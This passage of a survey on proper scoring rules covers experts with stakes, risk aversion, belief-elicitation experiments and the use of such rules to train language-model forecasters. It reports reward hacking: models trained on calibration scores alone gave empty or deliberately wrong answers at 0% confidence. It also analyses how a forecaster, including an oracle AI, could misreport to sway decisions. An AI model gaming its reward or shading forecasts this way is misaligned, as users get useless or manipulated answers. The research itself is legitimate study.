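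Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form, and that the rule is strictly proper exactly when S is. The company doesn't have to disclose its threshold if it promises to deduct the value of whatever decision it takes and the expert can check afterwards which decision that was. Keeping the threshold secret without making the deduction weakens the incentive to lie, but an expert with a good guess about the threshold will still misreport beliefs close to it.

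The deduction may make the expert prefer not to forecast. If she expects the company to develop the product anyway, she could stay silent and keep the whole benefit. To guarantee that no expert prefers silence, the company must be ready to pay up to the largest difference between what any two decisions are worth to her. The cheapest rule with this guarantee pays her exactly what she loses when the company takes a decision she didn't want, which here is 0.01 if it drops the product and nothing if it develops it. Her total is then 0.01 whatever she reports, so she is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. A strict incentive to tell the truth costs the company more. Boutilier suggests choosing experts whose interests match the company's, whose stakes are small compared with the company's own, or whose job obliges them to forecast.

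### A stake known only roughly

Suppose the company knows only that each value b(d, y) lies in an interval of width δ, and it deducts a number it picks from that interval. Boutilier shows that the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. In the worst case, the deduction is δ too small for the decision she wants and δ too large for the other one. If the company picks the same relative position in every interval, such as the midpoint, she can gain at most δ.

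A limit on the gain implies a limit on the misreport. If G″ is at least m everywhere, a misreport costs at least ½m(r−p)², and the expert won't pay more than she can gain. In the longer 2011 version of the paper, Boutilier derives the bounds

|r−p| ≤ √(4δ/m) in general, and |r−p| ≤ √(2δ/m) with the same relative position throughout.

The Brier score has m = 2, so the second bound is √δ. If the company knows the stakes to within 0.01, the expert may misreport by up to 10 percentage points. To reduce that to one percentage point, the company must know the stakes to within 0.0001.

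Boutilier also gives a bound proportional to δ, for rules under which every misreport lowers the expected score by at least a fixed multiple of the misreport's size. No scoring rule can do this at every belief, because the slope of the curve G would have to jump by at least a fixed amount at every point and would therefore rise without limit. The square-root bound is therefore the relevant one for smooth rules such as the Brier and log scores.

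Misreports near the threshold do limited damage, because the company is almost indifferent there. If a successful product earns $10 million and a failed one loses $10 million, developing a product with a 48% chance of success loses $400,000 on average, and developing one with a 40% chance loses $2 million.

Boutilier thinks it would be very unusual for a strategy officer to have no idea what a division head gains from a project. But the developers of an oracle AI want a scoring rule partly because they don't know which outcomes the system might prefer, so they may have no value for δ to put into the formula.

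### Larger payments and a steeper curve

A company that can't measure the stake could raise the reward for accuracy. If it multiplies the Brier score by K, misreporting p as r reduces the expert's expected reward by K(r−p)², and a stake of 0.01 can offset the loss from a misreport of at most 0.10/√K. Reducing that limit from ten percentage points to one therefore requires payments a hundred times as large.

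The other option is to penalise misreports more heavily where they change the decision. Boutilier recommends a curve that bends more sharply near the company's thresholds, especially where the wrong decision would be expensive. If payments are limited, this weakens the penalties elsewhere. For example, if the best and worst scores for each outcome can differ by at most one point, the slope of G can rise by no more than 2 in total between p = 0 and p = 1. Under the Brier score it rises evenly. Under the zero-one score, which gives 1 point if the outcome forecast as more likely occurs and 0 otherwise, the whole rise happens in a single corner at 50%. The table compares these two rules with an average of the two.

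| Rule | Cost of reporting 51% at a belief of 48% | Beliefs at which a stake of 0.01 pays for a report just over 50% | Cost of reporting 80% at a belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0009 | 40% to 50% | 0.010 |
| Average of the two | 0.020 | 49% to 50% | 0.005 |
| Zero-one score | 0.040 | 49.5% to 50% | 0 |

The averaged rule remains strictly proper and makes the penalty for the lie at 48% more than twenty times as large, but it halves the penalty for every misreport that stays on one side of 50%. If another manager uses the same forecast with a threshold of 70%, and the expert also has a stake of 0.01 in that decision, the largest worthwhile misreport for that decision rises from 10 points to 14. A steeper curve therefore suits a company that knows in advance which decisions the forecast will inform, but there is no obvious place to put the corner if many people will use the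 forecast for their own purposes.

The company could also make its decision partly random, so that a small change in the report causes only a small change in the chance of development. Suppose this chance rises steadily from 0 at a report of 40% to 1 at 60%. Under the Brier score, an expert with a stake of 0.01 then exaggerates by at most 2.5 percentage points instead of 10. But the company sometimes acts against its own interest. For example, it drops the product a quarter of the time when the report is 55%.

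### Paying for precision

The same flatness weakens the incentive to find out more. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, model a forecaster who must give the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. Every bias is equally likely at the start. Today the forecaster may flip the coin as often as it likes, at a cost of c per flip.

After n flips, one more flip raises the expected score by about p(1−p)G″(p)/(2n²). The forecaster stops when this gain falls below c, the cost of a flip in points, after about √(p(1−p)G″(p)/(2c)) flips. With a fair coin, the Brier score and c = 0.0001, the forecaster stops after about 50 flips, with a typical error of 7 percentage points. Halving the error would take 200 flips, which the forecaster will make only if c is a sixteenth as large or the score is multiplied by sixteen. In general, the error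 is proportional to the fourth root of c.

Neyman and colleagues use this result to compare rules. They scale the rules so that a report of 50% earns nothing and a forecaster who knows the coin's bias earns the same on average under each rule. When flips are cheap, the average error is proportional to an index, the integral of (x(1−x)/G″(x))^¼ from 0 to 1. The lowest possible index is 0.253, compared with 0.260 for the log score, 0.279 for the Brier score, and 0.296 for the spherical score, another common strictly proper rule. The average error is therefore about 10% above the minimum under the Brier score and 3% above it under the log score. A questioner using the Brier score would have to raise payments by almost half to remove that 10%. The results are exact only as the cost of a flip approaches zero, though simulations with larger costs give a similar ranking.

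The best rule is different when the forecaster can do only one piece of research. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) limit scores to between 0 and 1 and look for the rule that most rewards doing the research. Under that rule, the graph of expected score against belief is a V with its corner at the forecaster's initial belief. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) give an example in which research moves a belief of 50% to either 75% or 25%. Doing the research raises the expected score by 0.25 under a rule that works like the zero-one score, compared with 0.0625 under the Brier score.

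Like the zero-one score, the V-shaped rule has the drawback of giving the same score to all reports on the same side of the corner. Li and colleagues point out that adding a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule makes the V-shaped rule strictly proper too, but the penalty for most misreports is then also tiny. Rewarding research and protecting the company's decision may also conflict, because the first requires a corner at the initial belief and the second requires one at the decision's threshold.

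### Forecasters who dislike risk

A forecaster with no stake in the decision can still have a reason to misreport. Liu and Saona describe an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and receives 100 × (1 − (r−y)²) in money. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50% to get the certain 75.

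Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that this happens under every smooth, strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes symmetrically. A risk-averse forecaster reports a probability between its belief and 50%, and the more risk-averse it is, the closer its report is to 50%. They give an exact formula for one standard type of risk aversion. If the payment is b times the log score plus a constant, and α measures the forecaster's risk aversion, the reported odds are the true odds raised to the power 1/(1+αb). A forecaster that believes the probability is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, reports 67% when αb = 1. If the questioner triples the payments, αb becomes 3 and the report falls to 59%.

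Larger payments can therefore make reports less honest, although they are the obvious defence against an outside stake. They can also reduce the shading or make no difference, depending on how the forecaster's risk aversion changes with the amount of money involved. With two outcomes the report never crosses 50%, so this shading alone wouldn't change a company's decision if its threshold is 50%, but it could if the threshold is 70%.

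Risk aversion also gives an expert with a stake in the event a reason to misreport, even when the report can't affect the event. A manager who gets a bonus if demand is high can insure against losing it by understating the chance of high demand, which earns her a better score if demand is low. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, study such stakes in theory and in an experiment, and find complex distortions in what people report.

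If the questioner knows exactly how the forecaster values money, it can adjust the payments so that their value to the forecaster, rather than their amount in money, follows a proper score. Without that knowledge, ordinary payments can achieve very little. Liu and Saona consider rules that remain proper for every degree of risk aversion in their model. Except when the report is exactly 0 or 100%, the payment under such a rule either doesn't depend on the report or is a fixed higher amount if the outcome the forecaster reported as more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount otherwise. Such a rule reveals at most which outcome the forecaster thinks more likely.

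A third approach is to pay in lottery tickets. The score sets the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize, so a forecaster who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, however much it dislikes risk. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller say the evidence on whether such lotteries work is mixed. The method also can't use the log score without restricting the permitted reports, because the log score can be minus infinity, which can't be converted into a chance of winning.

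### The Pittsburgh urn experiment

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the lottery method on undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters selected either a red or a blue urn and told participants there was a 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80% chance that it was red. They then asked participants to report that chance on a slider. A report of q won $8 with probability 1−(1−q)² if the urn was red and 1−q² if it was blue. The instructions said that the most accurate guess had the best chance of winning.

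About 60 people took part in each version of the experiment, and the versions differed only in what participants learned about the incentives. One group could see the chances of winning for every position of the slider, while another was not shown them. Danz and colleagues counted a report as false if it differed from the stated chance.

| | Winning chances shown | Winning chances not shown |
|---|---|---|
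| False reports, all rounds | 41.5% | 21.7% |
| False reports when the stated chance was 50% | 24.6% | 23.7% |
| False reports when it was not 50% | 52.8% | 20.3% |
| Reports moved towards 50% when it was not 50% | 28.3% | 5.8% |

Seeing the incentives made people less honest. The false reports in the first group missed the stated chance by 17 points on average.

A small misreport barely lowers the chance of winning, which helps to explain this. A participant who knows that the chance of red is 80% has an 84% chance of winning by reporting 80% and an 83% chance by reporting 70%. The false report lowers the expected payment by 8 cents, but it raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. A report of 50% gives a 75% chance with either urn, and some participants wrote afterwards that they had chosen it for this reason.

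Results from two further groups support the view that the incentives were responsible. One group started without the numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning its reports had earned. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. The other group saw the numbers and had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any belief and report. When the stated chance was not 50%, 39.8% of this group's reports were false, and the false reports no longer leaned towards 50%. Trouble with the arithmetic therefore seems to explain only part of the effect. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who misreported.

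*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards 50%, but only in the original data. Danz and colleagues also show that the bias can change a study's conclusions. They reran an experiment on gender and competition that had found men to be more overconfident than women. The gap in confidence reappeared among participants who didn't see the winning chances, but not among those who did.

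When payments are this small, people's honest reports seem to result more from the instructions than from the payments. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, a later study by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared the lottery method and another theoretically sound method with asking people for their beliefs without rewarding accuracy. The two paid methods did not always produce better data.

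## Five language models trained on five proper rules

The Pittsburgh students read about their incentives and then decided what to report. With a language model, developers usually apply the scoring rule during training, through reinforcement learning. The model forecasts events, and the developers score each forecast against the outcome. They use the score as the reward, adjusting the model's weights to make high-scoring forecasts more likely.

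The proofs for proper rules show which report has the highest expected score, but training only moves a model towards that report, with a limited number of steps and outcomes to learn from. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of rule matters under these limits. Philip Tetlock, who ran the long study of political pundits, is a co-author.

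### One model, five rewards

The team trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. One question asked whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential run-off in February 2026. Each copy received news summaries from before a cutoff date, and a separate system worked out the answer from later articles without seeing the forecast. The team then tested the copies on another 965 questions, and the event happened in 28.5% of them.

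All five copies started from the same weights and trained for 200 steps on the same data with the same settings. They differed only in the reward, which was the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score or one of two rules from the beta family, which lets its user choose which probabilities matter most. In terms of Schervish's decision thresholds, the spherical score gives a threshold of 50% almost three times the weight of one near 0 or 100%. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low thresholds, with a peak at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50%.

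All five rules are strictly proper, but Beta(8,8) hardly penalises some misreports. A forecaster that believes 5% and reports 10% lowers its expected score by about 0.0000013. Under a Brier score scaled to the same total weight, the same misreport lowers it by 0.00125, roughly a thousand times as much.

### How a group of forecasts becomes an update

For each training question, the model writes eight answers, each with its own reasoning and a final probability. The training method, Dr. GRPO, scores each answer and subtracts the group's average from each score. It then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

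Suppose, for simplicity, that a group has four forecasts and the reward is the Brier score. The table shows each forecast's score minus the group average.

| Forecast | If the event doesn't happen | If it happens | On average, if the true chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.115 | −0.285 | +0.035 |
| 20% | +0.085 | −0.115 | +0.045 |
| 30% | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.035 |
| 60% | −0.235 | +0.365 | −0.115 |

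If the event doesn't happen, the update favours a forecast of 10% most, and if it does, 60%. The correct forecast, 20%, scores best only over many similar questions, where its advantage over 10% and 30% is just 0.01.

The more common method, GRPO, also divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.14 if the event doesn't happen and 0.24 if it does. After the division, the forecast of 10% averages +0.43 and the correct forecast of 20% averages +0.39, so training favours the overconfident forecast. The scores of low forecasts are more spread out when the event happens, and dividing by that larger spread shrinks the penalty for forecasting too low.

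Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found the same effect with the log score. In a simulation, they assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and trained a simple model to choose a forecast between 1% and 99%. With the division, the model came to forecast 1% for every category with a true probability below one half and 99% for every category above it. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The effect reinforces itself because the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more as the forecasts bunch towards one end.

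Even a strictly proper reward can therefore train a badly overconfident forecaster if the algorithm rescales the reward. Turtel and colleagues left out the division for this reason. They also left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. That penalty makes training balance accuracy against staying close to the old answers, so a model that started out saying 40% might still say more than 20% when 20% is its actual estimate.

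The rules were still not quite strictly proper, because the team scored every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% and every forecast above 99.9% as 99.9%. Moving a forecast further past either limit therefore did not change its score.

### The results

Each copy answered every test question five times, and the table shows averages over all the answers. The AUC is the chance that an event that happened was given a higher forecast than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Length is in tokens, the word fragments a language model produces.

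| Training reward | Log score | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUC | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | −0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | −0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | −0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | −0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | −0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (original model) | −0.559 | −0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

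A forecast of 28.5% on every question would have had a Brier score of −0.204. The original model scored somewhat better, and all five trained copies beat it by a statistically significant margin.

The log-trained and Brier-trained copies each had the best result on their own rule, but the other three did not. The Brier-trained copy beat the spherical-trained one on the spherical score, and the copy trained on Beta(8,8) came last of the five on the Beta(8,8) score. If each copy had reached the optimum for its own rule, another copy could have beaten it on that rule only through luck with the test questions. Beta(8,8) was probably a poor fit for this task, because most of the events were unlikely and the rule gives almost no reward for telling 5% from 10%.

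The differences between the better rules are small enough that chance in training can produce them. Turtel and colleagues trained the log and Brier versions three times each, changing only the random seed. The three Brier-trained copies had Brier scores from −0.1682 to −0.1635, a wider range than that of the four best rules in the table. On average, the log-trained copies did slightly better even on the Brier score, at −0.1651 against −0.1662, and the Brier-trained copies no longer led in AUC. The log-trained copies were still better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066. The team trained the other three versions only once, so each one's place in the table depends on a single run.

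The comparison also did not hold computation equal, because the copies trained on Beta(8,8) wrote about seven times as much as the spherical-trained copy. All five versions shared one learning rate, although their rewards have different scales, so some rules might do better with their own settings.

### Bias, information and noise

The team also compared the kinds of error behind the scores, using a method that Satopää, Tetlock and two colleagues had published in 2021. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when a model answers the same question with 20% one time and 35% the next. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that does track the outcome. Murphy's split of the Brier score can be calculated directly from the forecasts and outcomes, but its calibration error doesn't distinguish bias from noise. The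 2021 method does, but it assumes a particular statistical model of how forecasts arise.

The table gives the estimated percentage reduction in the original model's Brier penalty from each source. A negative number means the copy got worse in that respect.

| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
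| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

The log-trained and Brier-trained copies improved by almost the same amount overall, but in different ways. The log-trained copy became steadier, while the Brier-trained copy became better at picking up evidence about the outcome. This difference held up in the three-seed check, but the ranking by Brier score did not. Across the three pairs of runs, the Brier-trained copies had more information and the log-trained copies had less bias and less noise, each with an estimated probability above 99.9%. These probabilities depend on the statistical model, and there were only three runs per rule.

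Averaging removes noise but not bias, so it gives a rough independent check. When the team replaced the five answers to each question with their median, the Brier-trained copy's score improved by 0.0038 and the log-trained copy's by 0.0026, the smallest gain among the five copies. Someone might therefore prefer the Brier-trained copy if they can ask each question many times, but the log-trained copy if they act on a single answer.

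### Same ideal report, different forecasters

The same report is ideal under all five rules, but training on them produced five forecasters with different errors, so propriety alone doesn't determine which forecaster a developer gets. Nothing in the results suggests that the models were using their forecasts to influence anyone. But two copies whose average Brier scores differ by 0.0005 can give quite different answers to a particular question, and that difference is little reason to prefer either answer. A developer who trains several copies can choose which to release, even if the copies themselves have no discretion over their forecasts.

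Turtel and colleagues used only one base model, but *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) shows that the choice of base model matters too. Gan, Lee and Kang trained several small models to give probabilities for a fixed list of answers, using the same training questions and the same reward, a sum of the log and Brier scores. Two of the models, SmolLM2-1.7B and a single-pass version of Ouro-1.4B, have the same number of layers and were almost equally accurate after training, at 58.4% and 58.6%, but their expected calibration errors were 0.069 and 0.137.

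Gan and colleagues also trained a version of Ouro that runs its layers up to eight times and can answer after any pass. They applied the proper score after every pass during training. Accuracy rose from 70.4% after the third pass to 72.0% after the eighth, but the calibration error grew from 0.082 to 0.093 because the model's confidence kept rising after its answers had settled.

### Why a reward for being right produces overconfidence

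Much reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model says yes with probability p and no otherwise, and yes is correct 70% of the time. Its expected reward is the same as under the linear rule that failed in the first section, so training pushes p up to 1. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) expect models trained this way to be overconfident for that reason.

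They also describe a simple correction, which they credit to the developer of an open version of Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities. The model picks an answer at random according to its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that answer. Suppose yes is correct 70% of the time and p is the model's probability for yes. When p is 0.7, yes earns 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 on average and no earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so on average training no longer changes p. When p is 0.6, yes earns +0.1 on average and no earns −0.1, so training raises p.

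The general result takes one line. Let pₐ be the probability of answer a, let cₐ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not, and let ∇ stand for the change produced by a small adjustment of the model's weights. The standard update multiplies the reward by ∇ln pₐ. Since pₐ∇ln pₐ equals ∇pₐ, the average update is

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½∇Σ(pₐ − cₐ)².

The last expression is half the gradient of the Brier score, so on average this training follows the same path as training on the Brier score directly.

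The result holds only because the update treats the subtracted probability as a fixed number. A system that chose its probabilities to maximise this reward would not be honest. If it believed an event was 70% likely, stating 70% would earn 0 on average, while stating 60% would earn 0.54 − 0.52 = 0.02, the highest average available. This calculation doesn't show whether training ever produces a system that pursues its reward in this way. That separate question matters for Scientist AI, a proposed system that only estimates probabilities.

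A developer who knows the correct answer to every training question doesn't need to sample answers from the model. Antunes and colleagues avoid the randomness of sampling by training directly on the log and Brier scores. They see a use for reinforcement learning when the developer learns only how the chosen answer turned out. For example, an office that sends a letter to the wrong department finds out that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right. Some developers keep the reward for correctness and add a proper score for the model's stated confidence, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025).

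### AI forecasters and skilled humans in late 2026

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best humans on ordinary questions. The main evidence comes from two public comparisons.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. It searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

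The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a human baseline that hasn't been updated. Dominus (2026) raises a different problem with the market questions, which come with the current market price. None of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten that price, so those two may be close on these questions partly because both could see it.

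The forecasting platform Metaculus has a more current human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. In the individual rankings, professionals still held the top four places that summer, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

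In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to humans and bots, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best humans.

Most of the leading systems are specialised, but Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. Alexander considers it an open question how well AI handles conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how one event would change the chance of another.

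## A model that picks an answer and rates its confidence

In most of the examples so far, the forecaster supplies only a probability for a given event. Language models often get open questions, such as who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine, and have to supply the answer too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trains a model to do both, using reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, gives one answer and states a confidence q, its probability that the answer is correct.

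When the model chooses its answer, it also chooses the event whose probability it reports as q. This breaks the assumption that someone other than the forecaster fixes the question, so a reward that is strictly proper for a fixed event can favour useless answers.

### A perfect score for a wrong answer

Let q be the model's stated confidence, let c be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose the reward is the Brier score −(q−c)². For any given answer, the model does best by stating p, the probability it assigns to the answer being correct. Its expected reward is then −p(1−p), which depends on the answer it picks. A model that is 70% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia has an expected reward of −0.21 if it gives that answer. If it instead answers "Paris" with 0% confidence, its stated confidence is just as honest, and it gets 0, the highest possible reward, for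 a worthless answer.

The RLCR team saw this happen when they took a model they had already trained to answer trivia questions and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its Brier score and calibration error were perfect. In another run, the team applied the same reward only to the text after the answer, where the model discusses its uncertainty and states its confidence. The reward no longer pushed the model directly towards a different answer, and accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

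### A point for being right

RLCR avoids the problem by adding one point for a correct answer, so the reward is c − (q−c)². Its expected value is

p − (q−p)² − p(1−p) = p² − (q−p)².

The second term is zero when the confidence is honest, which leaves p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely and stating its real confidence. Canberra now scores 0.49 on average and Paris still scores 0.

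This works only if the point for correctness is large enough compared with the score for confidence. If the Brier score counts double, an honest model's expected reward is p − 2p(1−p) = 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. With the log score instead, it is p + p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p), which is negative whenever p is below about 65%. In either case, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is more than the model can expect from an honest attempt at a hard question. The table gives the expected reward for an honest confidence under each version.

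| Chance that the answer is correct | Brier score only | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + double Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

*Beyond Binary Rewards* proves a general condition under which the likeliest answer is always the best choice. Suppose a correct answer earns λ points on top of a proper score for the stated confidence. The condition is that, at every stated confidence, the proper score is at most λ higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. In terms of the convex curve G from the first section, an honest model with confidence p expects a total of λp + G(p), which must never decrease as p rises. This is hardest to satisfy at p = 0, where a convex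 curve has its lowest slope.

The Brier score's slope at zero is −1, so one point for a correct answer is just enough. If the Brier score's weight is above 1, the guarantee fails for some questions. At a weight of 1.1, for example, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected score than any answer with less than a 9% chance of being correct. The log score's slope at zero is minus infinity, so no finite bonus is enough. A developer could limit the log score by treating every confidence below 0.1% as 0.1%, but a correct answer would then have to earn at least ln 999, or about 6.9 points.

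### Results on trivia and mathematics

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to guess. For comparison, they trained a second copy with a reward of one point for each correct answer, regardless of its confidence. They also tested the models on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

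| Training reward | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | −0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | −0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 62.1% | −0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness + log | 59.5% | −0.22 | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

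RLCR nearly matched the accuracy of the correctness-only model and removed most of its overconfidence. In a separate pair of models tested on mathematics problems, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.10, and the correctness-only model reached 72.9% with an error of 0.26. RLCR's confidences are less informative about individual answers than its low calibration error suggests. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and stated 62.1% confidence for every answer would have a Brier score of about −0.235, only slightly worse than RLCR's −0.21.

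The log version did not collapse on HotpotQA, although its reward favours a deliberately wrong answer whenever the best answer has less than a 65% chance. It did collapse on a simpler task, in which the model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed the model to answer −1, which is never correct, with 0% confidence if it was really unsure. The log-trained model gave that answer almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. The Brier-trained model kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The team thinks the outcome depends on the data and model size. It may also matter that the prompt for the simple task included the evasive answer, so the model did not have to discover it during training.

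### Forecasting without a list of answers

The same reward can train a model to forecast events with no fixed list of outcomes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn news articles into about 52,000 questions with short answers. One example, made the same way from a later article, is who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The forecasting model, Qwen3-8B, gives an answer and a probability, and another language model judges whether the answer matches the true one, here Yulia Svyrydenko.

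The RLCR reward can also be derived from the Brier score over all possible answers, by giving every answer the model didn't name a probability of zero and adding 1 to the score. A correct answer given with confidence q then earns 1 − (1−q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

With this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples, because guessing added so little reward. The expected reward is p², so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, barely more than the 0 for "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues added a second point for correctness, which raises the value of that guess to 0.0525. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved without any loss on the original reward. The original reward already gave no incentive for wrong answers, but its incentive to attempt hard questions was too weak to have much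 effect in training.

The choice between two plausible answers has a similar weakness. Suppose a model gives one candidate for prime minister a 40% chance and another 39%. Under the RLCR reward, naming the second candidate lowers the expected reward from 0.160 to 0.152. A model that gained an extra 0.01 points from users reading the second name would therefore give that name, and could still state its confidence in that candidate honestly. If the two chances were equal, either name would give the same expected RLCR reward.

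A full list of candidates with a probability for each would remove this choice, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* notes that listing and scoring every possible answer is generally impractical. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, accepts a partial list and assigns a probability of zero to any outcome the agent leaves out. Another benchmark, *WorldReasoner* (2026), records only the selected answer and its confidence, even for multiple-choice questions. Its log score uses the confidence if the answer is correct and one minus the confidence if it is wrong. On its own, this score is again perfect when a forecaster selects an answer it knows is wrong and rates it at 0%, but the benchmark also measures accuracy.

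*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to several answers at once. The model gives, for example, three possible diagnoses for a patient, each with a confidence. It earns a point for each correct answer, minus the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. On medical questions the confidences were well calibrated. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Honest confidences would have earned a higher reward, but the model did not learn to give them. The calibration error of its top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give a single answer.

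### Two events at 50% each

A forecaster can honestly report the probability of each of several events and still leave out what the reader needs to know about how they are related. Suppose a factory has two suppliers, each with a 50% chance of failing this year, and will close only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the factory has a 25% chance of closing. If both suppliers depend on the same port and always fail together, the chance is 50%. If one supplier fails exactly when the other survives, the chance is zero.

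A forecaster that believes any of these three stories reports 50% for each supplier. The Brier score for each report is −0.25 whatever happens, so the total is always −0.5. Because only the separate supplier reports are scored, the forecaster can also state any probability from 0 to 50% that the factory will close, such as 10% or 45%, without changing its score.

The medical model has the same gap when several diagnoses can be correct at once. To judge the whole set, Puri and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one diagnosis is correct by multiplying the chances that each is wrong and subtracting the result from 1. This assumes that whether one diagnosis is correct is independent of whether the others are. For two diagnoses at 50% each, it gives 75%, but the true figure could be anything from 50% to 100%.

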